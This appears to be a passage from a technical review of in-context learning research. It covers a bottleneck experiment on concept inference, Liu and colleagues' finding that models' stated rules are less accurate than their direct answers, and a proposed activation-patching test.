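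*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* attributes its own transition to the amount of data per task. The transition disappeared when the number of tasks grew but the amount of data for each rare task stayed constant, whereas widening the model only delayed it. The two explanations are compatible, since a task with little data is slow to memorise and a wider model can store more tasks. But neither set of thresholds shows how many tasks a language model retrieves, because ordinary text isn't divided into separate, equally common tasks.

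### Forcing a model to infer the concept

A model can answer a query by inferring the concept behind the demonstrations, or by comparing the query with the demonstrations and averaging the answers of the most similar ones. Suppose the concept is "multiply by 3", the demonstrations are "1, 3" and "2, 6", and the query is 10. A model that infers the concept answers 30, while an average of the demonstrated answers can't exceed 6. If inferring the concept is what makes predictions reliable, a model that has to infer it should do better on unfamiliar cases. *Does learning the right latent variables necessarily improve in-context learning?* (ICML 2025) tested this.

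The researchers prevented such comparisons with a bottleneck. One transformer compressed all the demonstrations into a short vector, and a second network received only this vector and the query. They compared this design with a standard transformer of the same size, which can attend to the demonstrations while it processes the query. The tasks included several kinds of regression and classification, pattern puzzles from intelligence tests, a game in which potions transform stones, and predicting gene activity after experimenters switched off certain genes.

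Both designs did well on familiar cases, with the standard transformer slightly ahead. The researchers then drew the queries for regression and classification from a distribution three times as wide. For the other tasks, they combined familiar parts of the hidden concept in new ways. The bottleneck gave no significant advantage in either test. All the models became much worse at regression, though the standard transformer declined slightly less. They all performed fairly well on classification and the compositional tasks.

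In most cases, the bottleneck's short vector encoded the right concept, since a linear readout could recover it. Training the vector to match the true concept brought almost no further improvement. But replacing the second network with the true formula, such as multiplying the inputs by the inferred weights and adding up the results, greatly improved performance on unfamiliar cases and effectively solved most tasks. The exception was a task whose hidden concept was itself a small neural network, probably because its weights are too hard to infer from examples.

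Kobayashi and colleagues' ordinary transformer had the same weakness, and the true formula helps here for the same reason that their hypernetwork did.

The experiment gives weaker evidence about whether inference helps in general. A network that has learned to multiply small numbers may fail on larger ones even when given the exact weights, so the queries from a wider range mainly test arithmetic. The new combinations are a better test of concept inference, but the standard transformer already did well on them, so the bottleneck had little room to help.

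The bottleneck did make the concept easier to control. Using distributed alignment search, the researchers could change the concept in the short vector, and the model then gave the answers that the new concept implies. They couldn't do this in the standard transformer, which may have no representation of the concept, or may have one spread over many layers and tokens that the search missed.

### Right answers, wrong rules

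Liu and colleagues compared the models' answers with the rules that the models wrote down. They used 48 hidden rules about items with seven or eight attributes, only three or four of which could affect the label. One possible rule labels an item "HELP" if attribute 1 is medium or high and attribute 5 is low or medium, and "HURT" otherwise. In 47 of the 48 cases, only one rule fitted all of the first 100 demonstrations, and with 200 demonstrations this was true in all 48.

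The four models had 24 to 72 billion parameters. Depending on the model and the type of rule, they labelled 67–83% of new items correctly, while the rules they wrote down gave the right label for only 50–63%. Half the items belonged to each class, so guessing would give 50%. No model named exactly the relevant attributes. They listed 6.6 to 7.5 attributes on average, nearly all of those available, even though they were instructed to list only the relevant ones.

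A paired test compared direct answers with stated rules on the same items. If the two were equally reliable, the items where only one was right should split about evenly between them.

| Model | Only the direct answer was right | Only the stated rule was right | Right answers that the rule got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 84 | 18 | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76 | 33 | 32% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 86 | 34 | 39% |
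| Mistral-Small-24B | 90 | 22 | 39% |

McNemar's test, which calculates how likely such an uneven split is by chance, gave a probability below 1 in 10,000 for every model. These values are probably too low, because the test treats the items as independent, while one bad rule affects every item it labels. Still, the differences are large and in the same direction in all four models.

The models had less trouble applying a rule than finding one. When given the correct rule, they were 64–100% accurate, depending on the model, the type of rule and its wording. Asking the models to reason step by step or to revise their rules didn't reliably help.

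Part of the gap arises because a few extra conditions can ruin a written rule. If a rule that requires at least one condition to hold gains four irrelevant attributes, each with two of its three levels allowed, only 1 in 81 items that should be "HURT" will avoid all four extra conditions. The rule then labels almost everything "HELP" and scores about 51%. For rules of this type, the models' stated rules scored 50–51%. A model could therefore have a fairly good idea of which attributes matter most and still write a useless rule.

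Predicting an item's label also requires less evidence than identifying the rule, as the Bayesian account implies. For the rules that require at least m of four conditions, a median of 41,537 rival rules still fitted the data after 5 demonstrations, and a median of 4 did after 30. But rival rules often give the same label to a particular item. The median number of demonstrations needed to determine one item's label was between 7 and 21, compared with 14 to 52 for the whole rule. A model that averages over rules can therefore predict labels accurately long before the demonstrations identify the right rule. This can't explain the errors in the experiment, where the demonstrations had already eliminated nearly every rival.

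Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 3,000 rules of the "at least m" type almost closed the gap on test rules with new combinations of attributes. A stated rule counted as correct if it gave the same labels as the true rule.

| Training | Correct labels | Correct stated rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 0% |
| Stating rules only | 50% | 96% |
| Stating rules and labelling items | 98% | 97% |

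After the combined training, the model also correctly stated 94% of "all conditions" rules and 98% of "at least one condition" rules, although it had trained on neither type. Training only on rules reduced labelling accuracy to chance, so a model can learn to state a concept without being able to use it to answer, although this model may just have stopped giving one-word labels.

### From stating a rule to encoding it

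One objection to Liu and colleagues is that a model might encode a rule it can't put into words. They can't rule this out, because they didn't examine activations and left the link between stated rules and internal computation to future work. But the models' answers are only weak evidence for such a rule. The labels contain no noise, so a model that had the exact rule and applied it properly would label every item correctly, and these models labeled only 67–83% correctly. Comparing each item with similar demonstrations might well be enough for that accuracy.

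To help distinguish these explanations, a researcher could remove the demonstrations most similar to each query but keep enough of the others to identify the rule. Accuracy should fall sharply if the model relies on similar cases, and hardly at all if it has inferred the rule.

A patching experiment could then look for the rule itself. With only two possible labels, it has to make sure that a copied answer can't pass for a copied rule:

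1. Run the model on demonstrations of rule A, "HELP if attribute 1 is high", with a query whose answer is "HURT". Save the state at the last token.
2. Run it on demonstrations of rule B, "HELP if attribute 2 is high", with a query in which attribute 1 is high and attribute 2 is low. The normal answer is again "HURT".
3. Repeat the second run with the saved state in place of the original, trying one layer at a time.

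If the state carries a finished answer, the output should stay "HURT". If it carries rule A, later layers should apply that rule to the new query and answer "HELP". A patch that merely made "HELP" more likely would also pass this single test, so the researcher would need many queries on which the two rules disagree, including some that rule A labels "HURT" and rule B labels "HELP". Queries that separate rule A from close variants, such as "medium or high", would show how closely the transferred rule matches rule A.

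The saved state could also go into a prompt that asks for the rule. If both the labels and the written rule switched to A, the model would be using the same representation for both. Running the experiment before and after the combined training would show what the training adds. If the state already transfers the exact rule before training, the model mainly learns to put the rule into words. If the transfer works only after training, the training has probably taught the model to infer the rule.
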